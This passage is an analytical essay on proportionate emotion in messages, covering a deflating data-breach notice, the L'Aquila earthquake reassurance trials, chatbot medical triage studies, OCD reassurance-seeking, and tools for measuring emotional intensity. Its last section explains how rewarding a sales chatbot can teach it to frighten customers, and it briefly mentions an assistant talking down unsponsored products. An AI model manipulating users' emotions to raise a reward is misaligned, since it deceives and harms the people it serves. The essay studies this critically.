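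> Yesterday an intruder copied a file of our customers' email addresses and passwords. Anyone who has the file can log in to your account with us, and to any other account where you use the same password. Change those passwords today.

The shop is afraid of losing customers, so it sends this instead:

> We recently identified a **data event** involving **contact details and login credentials**. There were **no card numbers** in the file, and other retailers have had **much larger incidents** this year. Our website is working normally. **Most customers we have spoken to are not worried.** You can update your password **whenever it suits you**.

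Every sentence in the notice could be true. But "data event" and "login credentials" are euphemisms, and "involving" is so vague that readers may not realize anybody stole anything. Mentioning larger incidents elsewhere makes this one look small without making it less dangerous. The reassurance about card numbers comes before readers have learned what to worry about, and the sentence about other customers implies that a worried reader is overreacting. On the earlier invented scale, stolen passwords warrant worry between 4 and 7, but this notice might well leave a reader at 1.

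Some readers will underestimate the danger because the shop didn't mention that a thief can try the same password on their email. Others will work this out and still put off changing the password. They resemble Mason's Beatrice, whose guilt accurately represented her offence as grave but gave her only a weak urge to make amends.

The omission probably does more harm than the euphemisms. O'Keefe and Hoeken found that intense language hardly affects persuasion, so replacing "passwords" with "login credentials" may not have much effect by itself either. (Flat description can deflate pleasant emotions too, as when a shopping assistant describes unsponsored products more dully than sponsored ones.)

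### Legitimate calming

Calming someone who is too frightened isn't deflation. If a customer believes the first breach exposed her password, telling her that the intruder took only email addresses corrects an exaggerated appraisal. "You're overreacting" can also be true, but it gives her no reason to believe it.

Comforting someone whose fear is the right size can also be legitimate. A doctor who has told a patient that her tumour is aggressive might sit with her, explain what will happen next and promise to be there for the treatment. The patient may become calmer because she feels less alone or better able to cope, while still understanding how ill she is. If the doctor told her there was nothing to worry about, he would be denying that she had reason to be afraid.

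A useful test of reassurance is whether the speaker could answer a direct question truthfully without taking any of it back. The doctor could do so if the patient asked, "How dangerous is it?" If a customer asks the shop whether the thief can now get into her email, the shop has to either lie or admit that its notice was far too soothing.

### L'Aquila

For about three months before April 2009, small earthquakes shook the Italian city of L'Aquila and frightened its residents. On 31 March a government panel of experts, the Major Risks Commission, met there. According to DW's *Italian court clears experts in quake trial*, the public heard that there was "no danger" because the small shocks were relieving seismic pressure. Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of the national Civil Protection Department, made the "no danger" statement. Early on 6 April, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people.

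Local people customarily left their homes after strong shocks. Ciccozzi (2014), in *Il terremoto dell'Aquila e il processo alla Commissione Grandi Rischi*, argues that some of them stopped doing so because they had come to believe the "energy drain" theory. These people stayed indoors after two strong shocks that came within a few hours of each other before the fatal one.

This reassurance was particularly harmful because it changed how people interpreted later warnings. A strong shock may still make people think again if an official has said only that a large earthquake is unlikely. But it will comfort them if they believe that each shock releases energy and makes a large earthquake less likely. VelvetMag (2022) quotes Maria Grazia Piccinini, a lawyer whose daughter died in the earthquake, as saying that the young people in her daughter's building went to bed at two in the morning because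 they had heard exactly this.

In October 2012 a judge convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. He concluded that the reassurances had led 29 of the victims to change their behaviour, as News Sniffer's *L'Aquila earthquake scientists win appeal* reports. He also cited the draft minutes of the meeting, in which a regional official thanked the experts for statements that would let her reassure the public through the media.

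The scientists appealed. According to MirTesen's *Appeals court overturns manslaughter convictions of six*, a lawyer for one of them told the court that nobody on the commission had advised people to stay at home because of a discharge of energy, and that the minutes showed the opposite of a reassurance. The defence also argued that no clear causal link had been proven. In November 2014 the appeal court acquitted all six scientists and cut De Bernardinis's sentence from six years to two. Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015) reports that Italy's supreme court upheld both outcomes a year later.

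In the end, the courts upheld only the conviction of the official who had spoken to the public. They did not hold that scientists commit a crime by failing to predict an earthquake. The earthquake doesn't show how much fear residents should have felt the day before, since unlikely disasters sometimes happen. Some residents may have been too frightened during the months of tremors, but telling them there was "no danger" went well beyond correcting that, because it gave them a reason to drop an easy precaution.

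Civil courts have been harder on the victims. In 2022 a court in L'Aquila held that the victims of a building collapse that killed 24 people were 30 percent at fault, reasoning that it was objectively incautious to stay in and sleep after two shocks (L'Indipendente, 2022). A court later refused damages for students who had died, also on the ground that they had been incautious (L'Indipendente, 2024).

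The students may have been too calm for the danger, but their calm was justified if officials had told them the shocks were harmless. They were no more obviously at fault than the customer whose reliable friend misremembered the shop's notice.

### Medical advice that isn't urgent enough

Doctors and nurses use *triage* to decide how soon a patient needs care. *Under-triage* rates a case as less urgent than it is, and *over-triage* rates it as more urgent. Chatbots now often triage informally. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32 percent of US adults had used chatbots for health information in the past year. Of these, 41 percent said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a professional.

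Triage studies measure the advice given rather than the emotion it arouses. A chatbot that calmly tells someone to go to hospital now has not under-triaged her, however she feels. But advice to wait two days suggests that she needn't be very worried, so under-triage is a reasonable proxy for the kind of reassurance that could delay care.

OpenAI launched its consumer health service, ChatGPT Health, in January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested it on 60 patient descriptions written by clinicians. They varied each one in 16 ways, such as by changing the patient's race or having a relative play down the symptoms. In cases with a single correct answer, the service under-triaged the patient in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (51.6 percent) and over-triaged the patient in 83 of 128 responses to cases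 that only needed monitoring at home (64.8 percent).

Like the shop's notice, its explanations sometimes used a reassuring fact to play down a danger. For a patient with severe asthma, it identified rising carbon dioxide as an early sign of failing ventilation, then discounted it because he was "still speaking in full sentences". Another patient had thought about taking a lot of pills. A banner offering crisis support appeared in all 16 responses when the description contained no test results, but in none of the 16 when it included normal blood test results, which have little bearing on suicidal thoughts.

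Playing down symptoms had a less clear effect. When relatives or friends did so, the chatbot's advice changed more often in borderline cases (13.3 percent of responses, compared with 3.3 percent). But only 21 of the 40 changes across both conditions were towards less urgent care, so this is weak evidence that a relative's reassurance shifts the advice in that direction.

The figure for emergencies also rests on only four descriptions of two conditions, and asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. The service made no such errors in a further test on strokes and three other textbook emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same four descriptions to six other models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Under-triage was

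- 17 percent with the original prompt, which required one of four letters as an answer
- 50 percent when the researchers reworded the cases as patients' messages and let the models answer in prose
- 21 percent when the models had to answer those same messages with a letter.

Every prose answer scored as an error advised the patient to see someone the same day, often with instructions to go to the emergency department if a symptom or test got worse. The scoring put this advice in the category for care within 24 to 48 hours. A patient who read the full answer might have been about as worried as she should be, so the 50 percent figure probably overstates how reassuring the models were.

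Psychiatric cases show the opposite bias, toward overstating urgency. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots on 112 descriptions at four levels of urgency. Of the 786 errors, 763 were too urgent. The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies, and in those 23 cases they advised care within 24 to 48 hours. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three chatbots on respiratory questions, with 150 responses from each.

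| Chatbots and cases | Under-triage of the most serious cases | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health, general medicine | 51.6% | 64.8% of home-care cases |
| 15 chatbots, psychiatry | 5.5% | 53.8% of routine cases |
| ChatGPT-5.5, respiratory | 8% | 5.3% of all cases |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, respiratory | 16% | 6.7% of all cases |
| Grok 4.1, respiratory | 22% | 7.3% of all cases |

The studies define serious cases differently, so the rows can't be used to rank the chatbots. They do show that chatbots don't lean consistently towards alarm or comfort. Patients also can't rely on a chatbot's confidence to spot the dangerous errors. In the psychiatric study, the chatbots reported high confidence in all 23 emergencies they under-triaged. *ELICITED* (2026), which includes the newer GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, also warns that a model can badly under-rate a case without becoming less confident.

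None of these experiments followed real patients to see whether they waited too long. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found under-triage rates between 2 and 17.2 percent but no reports of serious harm caused by AI triage. In one study it covers, 53 percent of patients the tool rated as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. People also ignore alarming advice, so the rate of bad advice is a poor estimate of how many people delay care.

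### Reassurance that is true every time

People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) have distressing intrusive thoughts and perform compulsions to relieve the distress. Asking for reassurance can be one of these compulsions. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* (Zaboski, Sugino and King, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks a chatbot whether he could have caught HIV from a door handle.

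Suppose the chatbot tells him that he couldn't have. This is correct, and his fear drops to about the right level. An hour later the doubt returns and he asks again. In the standard treatment, patients face what they fear without performing the compulsion, and learn that the catastrophe they expect doesn't happen. An instant answer ends the uncertainty before he can learn this. Relatives eventually get tired of answering or refuse, but a chatbot can answer indefinitely.

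Each calming answer in a series is legitimate on its own because it corrects an exaggerated fear, but the series as a whole may keep that fear alive. Checking whether each answer leaves its reader with the right amount of emotion would miss this.

The evidence is thin so far. Zaboski and colleagues acknowledge that no study has tested whether reassurance from AI interferes with learning in this way. In *Reassurance Robots*, Barkhuff (2026) analysed 100 Reddit posts about OCD and AI and classed 31 as describing compulsions that involved AI. One person wrote that friends probably thought the OCD had improved, but the person was now asking ChatGPT the questions instead. Another reported that ChatGPT had stopped giving reassurance. Barkhuff coded the posts alone and didn't sample them randomly, so the posts show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

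A simulation in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) seems to suggest the opposite. A language model played users with various psychiatric vulnerabilities in 810 conversations with nine chatbots, and another model rated how concerning the chatbots' replies were. Ratings were lowest for users with OCD and for users seeking reassurance, and higher for users who played down their symptoms. However, the conversations lasted at most ten exchanges, and the harm that Zaboski and colleagues describe would build up over weeks.

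Chatbots can't solve the problem by sounding more worried. *The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* (2025) argues that overcautious answers to health questions are dangerous for people with anxiety or OCD. It cites research suggesting that 30 to 50 percent of people who look up health questions online already have health anxiety. When a frightened person asks about a harmless symptom, a good chatbot might answer once, say what would change the answer, and decline to go over it again.

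### Whether the two errors are equally serious

Ramaswamy and colleagues call the risks of triage asymmetric, because under-triage can be fatal while over-triage mainly uses up medical resources. If so, a chatbot should lean towards urgency, and perhaps a speaker who isn't sure how much fear a danger merits should lean towards too much.

Suppose a man with chest pain has a 5 percent chance of a heart attack, and sending him home with one would be 50 times as bad as sending him to hospital unnecessarily. (These figures are invented.) The expected harm is 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 if he is sent home and 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 if he is sent to hospital, so he should go, even though he is very probably fine.

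Now suppose the hospital is so crowded that an unnecessary visit does five times as much harm, because it delays other patients. The expected harm of sending him there is then 0.95 × 5 = 4.75, so the better advice may be to see his own doctor first. But the crowding doesn't reduce the danger to his heart, so his condition merits as much fear as before.

The psychiatric study found something similar in chatbots, which ranked cases by urgency in much the same order and differed mainly in where they set the thresholds between categories. Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies also tended to over-triage more. If one kind of error does more harm than the other, that is a good reason to move the thresholds, but it doesn't make a routine case any more dangerous.

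How much fear a heart attack merits depends partly on how bad it would be for the man. It doesn't depend on the consequences of giving him the wrong advice or of his feeling the wrong amount of fear. Those consequences give us only a practical reason to frighten or calm him, like the widowed parent's reason to grieve less. Too little fear and too much are equally failures of fit, even when too little is far more likely to kill.

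Overstating a risk can also do harm. Over-triage can harm other patients by causing crowding, and people who receive too many false alarms may stop listening. *CARE-Bench* notes that clinicians often override automatic medication alerts.

False reassurance can do more harm than a false alarm, but a speaker can usually allow for this without exaggerating the danger. A doctor can tell a patient that his pain probably isn't a heart attack but that he should go to hospital now in case it is. Before the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, an official could have said that a large earthquake was unlikely, but that people should still go outside after a strong shock. Residents who believed him would have had less to fear during the months of tremors, and a good reason to leave the house on the night of the earthquake.

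## Measuring emotional intensity in text and speech

It is harder to measure how worried a chatbot's answer leaves a patient than to score its advice, partly because a single message can involve four different amounts of emotion. Suppose a bored employee at the online shop writes the urgent notice about the leaked email addresses. On the invented scale from 0 to 10, the amounts might be:

- *expressed* intensity, or how strong an emotion the notice conveys (8)
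- *felt* intensity, or how strongly its author feels (1)
- *evoked* intensity, or how strongly a particular customer feels after reading it (7)
- *warranted* intensity, or the range of strengths that fits the breach (2 to 5).

To show that the notice inflated the customer's worry, we need the last two. Most automatic tools estimate the first, because people can judge it from the text alone. Expressed intensity is some evidence of what the author felt and what readers will feel, but the bored employee shows how much these can differ.

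### Word lists

The simplest tool is a list that gives each word a score. The NRC VAD Lexicon, named after Canada's National Research Council, scores words for valence, arousal and dominance (how powerful or in control something seems). *Obtaining Reliable Human Ratings of Valence, Arousal, and Dominance* (Mohammad, 2018) presents the first version, which scores about 20,000 English words from 0 to 1. For arousal, "abduction" gets 0.990, "homicide" 0.973 and "napping" 0.046.

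To score a whole text, researchers usually average the scores of its words, as *Language-based Valence and Arousal Expressions between the United States and China* (2024) does for social media posts. But averaging ignores how the words combine. "It was a homicide; he wasn't napping" is alarming, and "It wasn't a homicide; he was napping" is a relief. Yet if we count only the two words whose scores are given above, both sentences get (0.973 + 0.046) ÷ 2 = 0.51.

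High arousal can also be positive, so it needn't mean fear or anger. The instructions in *NRC VAD Lexicon v2* (Mohammad, 2025) give "party" as an example of a positive, active word and "murderer" as a negative, active one. A researcher who wants to measure worry could instead use the NRC WorryWords Lexicon, which scores over 44,000 words from calmness to anxiety.

Lists can also differ in which of the four amounts they come closest to measuring. Mohammad's raters chose the words most *associated* with arousal. For an older list, Warriner and colleagues asked people how they felt while reading each word, according to the instructions quoted in *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications* (2024). Those ratings are closer to evoked intensity, although reading the word "gun" on a screen is very different from reading a threat. The two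 lists' arousal scores correlate at only 0.615. Warriner's arousal ratings were rather noisy, but a standard correction for noise would raise the correlation only to between 0.7 and 0.8. The different questions may explain some of the remaining gap.

A newer tool, described by Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion Index*, counts features of persuasive writing. It sorts words that signal intensity into four tiers:

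| Tier | Examples |
|---|---|
| Extreme | catastrophic, devastating, horrific |
| Strong | absolutely, extremely, critical |
| Moderate | significant, substantial, considerable |
| Weak | really, very, quite |

For most of its word lists, the index converts the number of matches per 100 words, *r*, into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 − e^(−0.5*r*)

A 50-word notice with one match has *r* = 2 and scores 0.63. Two matches raise the score to 0.86 and four raise it to 0.98. That is already near the maximum, so a notice with eight matches scores about the same as one with four. This is a drawback for measuring proportion, since we want to detect the difference between strong and hysterical language.

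"We are extremely sorry about this very small error" contains words from two tiers but would alarm nobody. Conversely, the shop's false notice about stolen bank details contains none of the table's examples. The index also lists "catastrophic" both as extreme language and as a sign of a severe threat, so it may score an accurate report of a catastrophe much like an exaggerated report of a mishap. Gong and colleagues state that the index doesn't determine whether a claim is true, which means it can't estimate warranted intensity.

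In a test of the index, people compared a high-scoring text with a low-scoring one without knowing the scores. They picked the higher-scoring text as showing more of the feature in 86 percent of 289 comparisons. That figure covers all 15 of the index's dimensions, most of which aren't about emotion. Telling a high-scoring text from a low-scoring one is also easier than telling how far apart they are.

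### Best-worst scaling

People use rating scales differently, so one person's 6 may be another's 8. *Best-worst scaling*, which Mohammad used for the first NRC lexicon, avoids this by asking for comparisons. Raters see a few items, usually four, and pick the one with the most of some quality and the one with the least. An item's score is

(times chosen as most − times chosen as least) ÷ times shown.

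Suppose ten people read four notices about the leaked email addresses and pick the most and least alarming. The soothing notice mentions "a data event involving some contact details". The plain one says what happened, the urgent one adds "ransacked" and a midnight deadline, and the false one claims that the intruder took bank details. (The counts are invented.)

| Notice | Most alarming | Least alarming | Score | Rescaled to 0–1 |
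|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 0 | 7 | (0 − 7) ÷ 10 = −0.7 | 0.15 |
| Plain | 0 | 3 | (0 − 3) ÷ 10 = −0.3 | 0.35 |
| Urgent | 3 | 0 | (3 − 0) ÷ 10 = 0.3 | 0.65 |
| False | 7 | 0 | (7 − 0) ÷ 10 = 0.7 | 0.85 |

If a rater picks the false notice as most alarming and the soothing one as least, we know how she would order five of the six possible pairs, all except the plain and urgent notices. With thousands of items, raters see many overlapping sets. Each word in the NRC lexicon appeared in eight sets of four, and at least six people judged each set.

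To check whether the scores were repeatable, Mohammad randomly split the judgments into two halves and computed scores from each. The two sets of arousal scores had a correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.69 for Warriner's ratings. But rating scales can also produce stable scores. For the 2025 version, Mohammad had people rate new words and phrases on a seven-point scale, with about eight ratings each, and the correlation for arousal was 0.98.

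The scores only place each notice relative to the others in the set. If the shop added a ransom demand and a death threat to the set, its false notice would score lower. So a score of 0.85 doesn't mean the notice is too alarming. Researchers could instead ask which of several *breaches* merits the most worry but, as with Hurka's ratios, the answers wouldn't show how much worry any one breach merits.

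### Predicting intensity from whole texts

A *regressor* is a program that predicts a number. Researchers train one on texts that people have already scored, then test it on new texts. It can learn from word order and context, so it may handle "wasn't a homicide" correctly. The outrage classifier that Brady and colleagues used on Twitter was trained in a similar way, but it sorts tweets into those that express outrage and those that don't. If a user's complaints about injustice went from irritated to furious, a count of outraged tweets might stay the same.

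SemEval, an annual series of language-processing competitions, gives an idea of how accurate current systems are. In one track of *SemEval-2025 Task 11* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025), systems had to predict the intensity of six emotions in short texts, from 0 (none) to 3 (high). The correct answers came from annotators, usually at least five per text, who judged what the speaker seemed to feel. These ratings measure expressed intensity, and Muhammad and colleagues don't claim to know what the speakers really felt.

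The 2026 competition included a task about felt intensity. US service-industry workers wrote short essays or lists of feeling words and rated their own valence from 0 to 4 and arousal from 0 to 2. The system described in *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues, 2026) won overall, placing first of 25 teams on arousal and sixth on valence.

| What the system predicted | Correlation | Organisers' baseline |
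|---|---|---|
| Expressed intensity, Russian (2025 winner) | 0.925 | 0.877 |
| Expressed intensity, English (2025 winner) | 0.840 | 0.641 |
| Expressed intensity, Algerian Arabic (2025 winner) | 0.650 | 0.016 |
| Authors' own valence (Hryhoryeva and colleagues) | 0.667 | 0.557 |
| Authors' own arousal (Hryhoryeva and colleagues) | 0.554 | 0.299 |

The two competitions used different texts and scales, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. But we would expect felt intensity to be harder to predict than annotators' ratings, because annotators and software work from the same words, whereas an author may leave out how she feels or write "fine" on a terrible day. Hryhoryeva and colleagues' success with arousal came largely from people whose earlier entries and ratings the system had, so it evidently helps to know what a particular person means by "fine".

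Some larger systems still include word lists. *Khaleesiyali at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (Tee, 2026) added scores from the NRC lexicon to a trained language model and reached an average correlation of 0.547 across valence and arousal, compared with about 0.61 for Hryhoryeva and colleagues.

Hryhoryeva and colleagues also tried to predict how a person's feelings would change by the next entry. Their best version used only the person's identity and recent ratings, not the text. For arousal, its correlation was 0.683, barely above the 0.670 that the organisers got from the latest rating alone. Recent ratings are bound to predict change to some extent, since a person at the top of the scale can't go any higher. This matters when studying how messages affect people, because an agitated customer who calms down after reading a notice might have calmed down anyway. Measuring the notice's effect requires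 comparing her with similar customers who didn't read it.

Most of these tools also give a text a single score, even if it mentions several objects. A customer might be furious about the shop's sales tactics and indifferent to the breach. *SemEval-2026 Task 3* (2026) measured valence and arousal towards particular aspects or issues, which is closer to what judging proportion requires.

### Language models as judges

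Instead of training a regressor, researchers can ask a language model to score a message on a given scale. Hryhoryeva and colleagues used a similar approach in their winning entry on authors' feelings. They gave GPT-5 some example texts with correct labels, asked it for an emotion word for each new text, and converted those words into numbers. In trials with a smaller model, asking for the numbers directly worked no better.

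In early trials, the researchers also noticed that the model tended to give strong scores, so they told it to choose the weakest level of valence or arousal that the text supported. A model that scores too strongly could make an ordinary notice look inflated, but the instruction might overcorrect and hide real inflation. Checking for either error requires comparing the model's scores with people's.

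Correlation is a poor test for such errors, because a judge's correlation with human ratings doesn't change if it adds 2 points to every score. Hryhoryeva and colleagues also report average errors, which can rank setups differently. In their trials on valence, one setup had a slightly higher correlation than another (0.670 against 0.661), but its scores were further from the authors' ratings on average (0.64 points against 0.57).

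### Speech

A customer could say "They've got my email address" calmly or scream it, and the transcript would be the same. Software that predicts arousal from speech typically measures *acoustic features* such as loudness, pitch and speaking rate, or uses a neural network to learn features from the recording. Researchers train the software to match listeners' ratings of the clips, so it estimates expressed intensity.

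These features have other causes too. A speaker sounds louder if she is close to the microphone, and somebody who has just run upstairs may sound more agitated than she is. Recordings of actors also make the task look easier than it is, because actors try to make an emotion audible, whereas a frightened customer on the phone may be trying to hide it.

Researchers in this field often measure accuracy with the *concordance correlation coefficient* (CCC), which penalizes scores that are consistently too high, too low or too spread out. For human ratings *x* and predictions *y*,

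CCC = 2 × covariance(*x*, *y*) ÷ [variance(*x*) + variance(*y*) + (mean of *x* − mean of *y*)²].

It is 1 only when every prediction equals the human rating. Suppose listeners rate three clips 2, 3 and 4.

- If the software predicts 4, 5 and 6, the ordinary correlation is a perfect 1. But the means differ by 2, so the CCC is 1.33 ÷ (0.67 + 0.67 + 4) = 0.25.
- If it predicts 1, 3 and 5, the ordinary correlation is again 1. The means now agree but the predictions are too spread out, so the CCC is 2.67 ÷ (0.67 + 2.67) = 0.8.

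The same formula works for text. It is a better test than correlation for any tool meant to show that an emotion is too strong, because a tool can overstate every intensity by the same amount without lowering its correlation.

### Estimating the effect of a chatbot's reply

Park, Afroogh and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Feel Comfortable?*, try to detect when a chatbot's replies make a conversation more distressing even though they contain no abusive language. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next piece of text. Their method, GAUGE, uses these probabilities as well as the words the model chose.

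1. At each point in a reply, GAUGE looks up how probable the model considered each word on a list taken from the NRC Emotion Lexicon. It records the logarithm of each probability, which is always negative and is closer to zero for likelier words.
2. It averages these figures over the whole reply, giving one number per word.
3. It compares the resulting pattern with a reference pattern. Park and colleagues built the reference from dialogues labelled safe or harmful, by moving it towards the patterns of harmful replies and away from those of safe ones.

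The comparison is a cosine, which is 1 when two patterns point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Suppose the list contained only "hopeless" and "calm", and the reference pattern was (0.8, −0.6). If a reply's averages were (−4, −10), "hopeless" would be much likelier than "calm", and the score would be

[0.8 × (−4) + (−0.6) × (−10)] ÷ √(4² + 10²) = 2.8 ÷ 10.8 = 0.26.

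In an invented example, a reply with averages of (−8, −6) would score −0.28. A second score measures how unusually likely the risky words are, to catch replies that stay in a dark mood without getting darker.

A high value on the first score, which Park and colleagues call "Negative Risk Shift", means that the reply resembles harmful ones in which emotional words were likely. Despite its name, the score doesn't measure a change in the user's feelings. Nobody measured those, and the labels used to calibrate the method concern safety, not emotion. Finding out whether the reply upset anyone would require asking people how they felt before and after reading it.

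GAUGE scored a harmful test dialogue higher than a safe one about 67 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for Llama Guard, a widely used safety filter, and 50 percent for guessing. In a test of 299 prompts that a chatbot shouldn't answer for a child, GAUGE missed 6 percent and Llama Guard missed 97 percent. However, Park and colleagues don't report how often harmless prompts were wrongly flagged, which matters because a filter that blocked everything would have missed none of the 299.

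They also acknowledge that "I understand why you feel hopeless" might get a high score simply because it contains negative words. This is a serious limitation for judging proportion, because a reply that names a grieving user's sadness may leave that sadness as strong as it should be.

### Where the tools fail

Quotation causes similar trouble to negation. If a customer writes "I'm absolutely devastated" and the shop's chatbot replies, "You said you were absolutely devastated. Your password is safe," a score based on a word list counts the customer's language as the chatbot's. Irony is even harder to handle. "Oh no, a catastrophic leak of the address I give to every pizza place in town" contains an extreme word, but its author is mocking the idea that the leak matters. Gong and colleagues say their index handles irony and sarcasm poorly.

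A word's strength can change with dialect or translation. The Persuasion Index treats "quite" as a weak intensifier, but in British English "quite good" is often fainter praise than "good". About 95 percent of the people who rated words for the 2025 NRC lexicon lived in the United States, so its scores may be less accurate for speakers elsewhere. The comparison of American and Chinese posts used a translated version of the lexicon for Chinese. If a translated word is more or less exciting than the original, one country could seem calmer than it should.

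The low score for Algerian Arabic in the 2025 competition may also reflect a failure on dialect, but the sources of the texts differed as well. The Algerian Arabic texts came from a novel translated from French, whereas much of the English data came from Reddit.

Averages can hide disagreement between raters. A notice that terrifies half of a group and leaves the other half unmoved can have the same average as one that everybody finds moderately worrying. High repeatability doesn't rule this out, because the averages from two large groups of raters can match even when individuals differ widely. In Chen and colleagues' study of emotional fallacies, for example, raters hardly agreed on individual arguments. Processing the ratings can also shift them. Muhammad and colleagues averaged their annotators' scores and then rounded up to a whole number. If "rounded up" is meant literally, an average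 of 1.2 becomes 2, and texts look more intense than the annotators found them.

A language model used as a judge may also share the bias of the model it is judging. If a chatbot has learned from alarming news stories to treat any data breach as an emergency, a judge trained on the same stories may rate its replies as measured. If the judge is also used to set how much worry a breach merits, it may set that too high by the same amount, and the chatbot's replies will appear perfectly proportionate. Another company's model helps only if it learned something different. Human judges can share a bias too, like Adam Smith's spectators, but it need not be the same bias as the chatbot's.

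### An illustrative audit

An audit for proportion has to compare how much emotion replies arouse in people with how much the facts warrant. The following design is an illustration, and all its numbers are invented.

The auditor asks a chatbot, "An intruder got into an online shop I use. What should I make of it?" She adds one of four endings, in which the intruder copied nothing, email addresses, email addresses and passwords, or email addresses, passwords and bank details. The rest of the question, including its calm tone, stays the same. Each ending after the first adds to what the intruder copied in the one before, so their order of severity is clear.

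A panel reads the four sets of facts without seeing the replies. Each member gives the lowest and highest levels of worry, from 0 to 10, that would be reasonable for a customer. The median lowest and median highest levels form the warranted range. Other people then read a set of facts with the chatbot's reply, imagine being the customer and report how worried they feel. The auditor can use a model judge to score thousands more replies if its scores match these people's on a sample.

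She plots each breach as a point, with the midpoint of its warranted range along the bottom and the readers' average worry up the side. If the two always match, the points lie on a diagonal line. The last three columns show readers' worry for three chatbots whose points don't all fall on that line.

| What the intruder copied | Warranted range | Midpoint | Raised line | Steeper line | Flat line |
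|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0–3 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 6 |
| Email addresses | 2–5 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 3 | 6 |
| Email addresses and passwords | 4–7 | 5.5 | 7.5 | 6 | 6 |
| Email addresses, passwords and bank details | 6–9 | 7.5 | 9.5 | 9 | 6 |
| CCC with the midpoints | | | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0 |

A *raised* line means that readers' worry is too high by about the same amount in every case. Readers still distinguish a small breach from a large one, so the correlation with the midpoints is perfect, but each score is above its range. A line the same distance below the diagonal would indicate deflation.

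A *steeper* line means that replies exaggerate the differences between breaches, leaving readers too calm about minor ones and too frightened by serious ones. Every score in this example is still within its range, so the auditor couldn't call any single reply disproportionate, but she could report that the chatbot's replies separate the cases more than the panel did. She should also test more serious breaches, where the excess would probably grow.

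A *flat* line means that severity makes no difference, so readers feel as worried about an intruder who took nothing as about one who has their bank details. An auditor who tested only the password breach would find a score of 6, well within the range for that breach, and miss the problem. A flat line can also be low. If the replies left readers at 2 whatever had happened, as the shop's soothing notice might, they would be about right for the mildest breaches but dangerously reassuring about the worst.

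The chatbot may not be responsible for the shape of the line, however, because readers might already be too worried about data breaches before they read any reply. To check this, a further group, assigned at random, should report their worry after reading the facts alone. If their line is just as high, the reply hasn't increased readers' worry, although it hasn't corrected an overreaction either. Readers who avoid the extremes of the scale will also produce a flatter line even if the replies are proportionate, so the auditor should include some replies that people have written to be mild or alarming and check that the scores spread out as they should.

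She should also ask readers what they believe the intruder took, to find out whether any excess worry comes from false beliefs or from the chatbot's tone.

A result for data breaches may not carry over to other subjects. Judging by the triage tests, the same chatbot could have a raised line for one kind of danger and a low one for another. Averaging the two lines could produce one close to the diagonal even if the chatbot gets hardly anything right.

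## Whether language models optimized to persuade escalate emotion

An audit might find that a chatbot's replies leave readers too worried about small breaches, but it wouldn't identify the cause. One possible cause is *optimization*, which means adjusting a model, or choosing among its outputs, to do better on some measure of success (the *reward*). Suppose the online shop builds a chatbot to sell its security subscription and rewards it for each sale. Nobody asks the chatbot to frighten customers, but it may learn to if frightening replies sell more subscriptions.

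### How a reward can raise intensity

Imagine that the chatbot drafts four replies to a question about the leaked email addresses, and the shop tries each on 100 customers. (The numbers are invented.)

| Reply | Worry expressed (0–10) | Subscriptions sold | Subscriptions kept after a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Concerned | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Urgent | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Panicky | 8 | 3 | 1 |

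The four replies express an average worry of 5. If the shop trains the chatbot on one copy of a reply for every subscription it sold, the average in the training data is

(2 × 2 + 3 × 4 + 4 × 6 + 3 × 8) ÷ 12 = 5.3.

If it uses one copy for every subscription that a customer kept, the average is

(2 × 2 + 2 × 4 + 1 × 6 + 1 × 8) ÷ 6 = 4.3.

So the same replies can push the chatbot towards more worry or less, depending on what the shop counts. In general, when training examples are in proportion to the reward,

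change in average intensity = covariance(intensity, reward) ÷ average reward.

If intensity and reward are unrelated, the covariance is zero and this kind of training doesn't escalate emotion.

A chatbot trained on the replies that sell most would write more urgently even if urgent replies sell more only because they are longer. Likewise, a model that learns from shares would write more emotionally if emotional wording correlates with sharing, whatever explains the correlation.

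The reward also needn't favour ever more emotion. In this example sales peak at the urgent reply, so repeated training would probably settle near 6, short of panic. But if customers buy most readily at 6 whatever the intruder took, the chatbot will learn to sound equally urgent about every breach, which would produce the flat line in the illustrative audit. The reward depends on the facts of the breach only to the extent that customers' decisions do, for example if they don't buy when the chatbot panics about a stolen email address.

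A company can also instruct a chatbot to persuade, without using any reward. The model then relies on what it has already learned about persuasive writing, which may not work. With *selection*, the company uses a reward to score several replies and sends the best one. With *training*, it changes the model so that it tends to write high-scoring replies. Experiments with instructions therefore show what models write when told to persuade, while experiments with selection and training show what a reward favours.

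### Instructions to sell books

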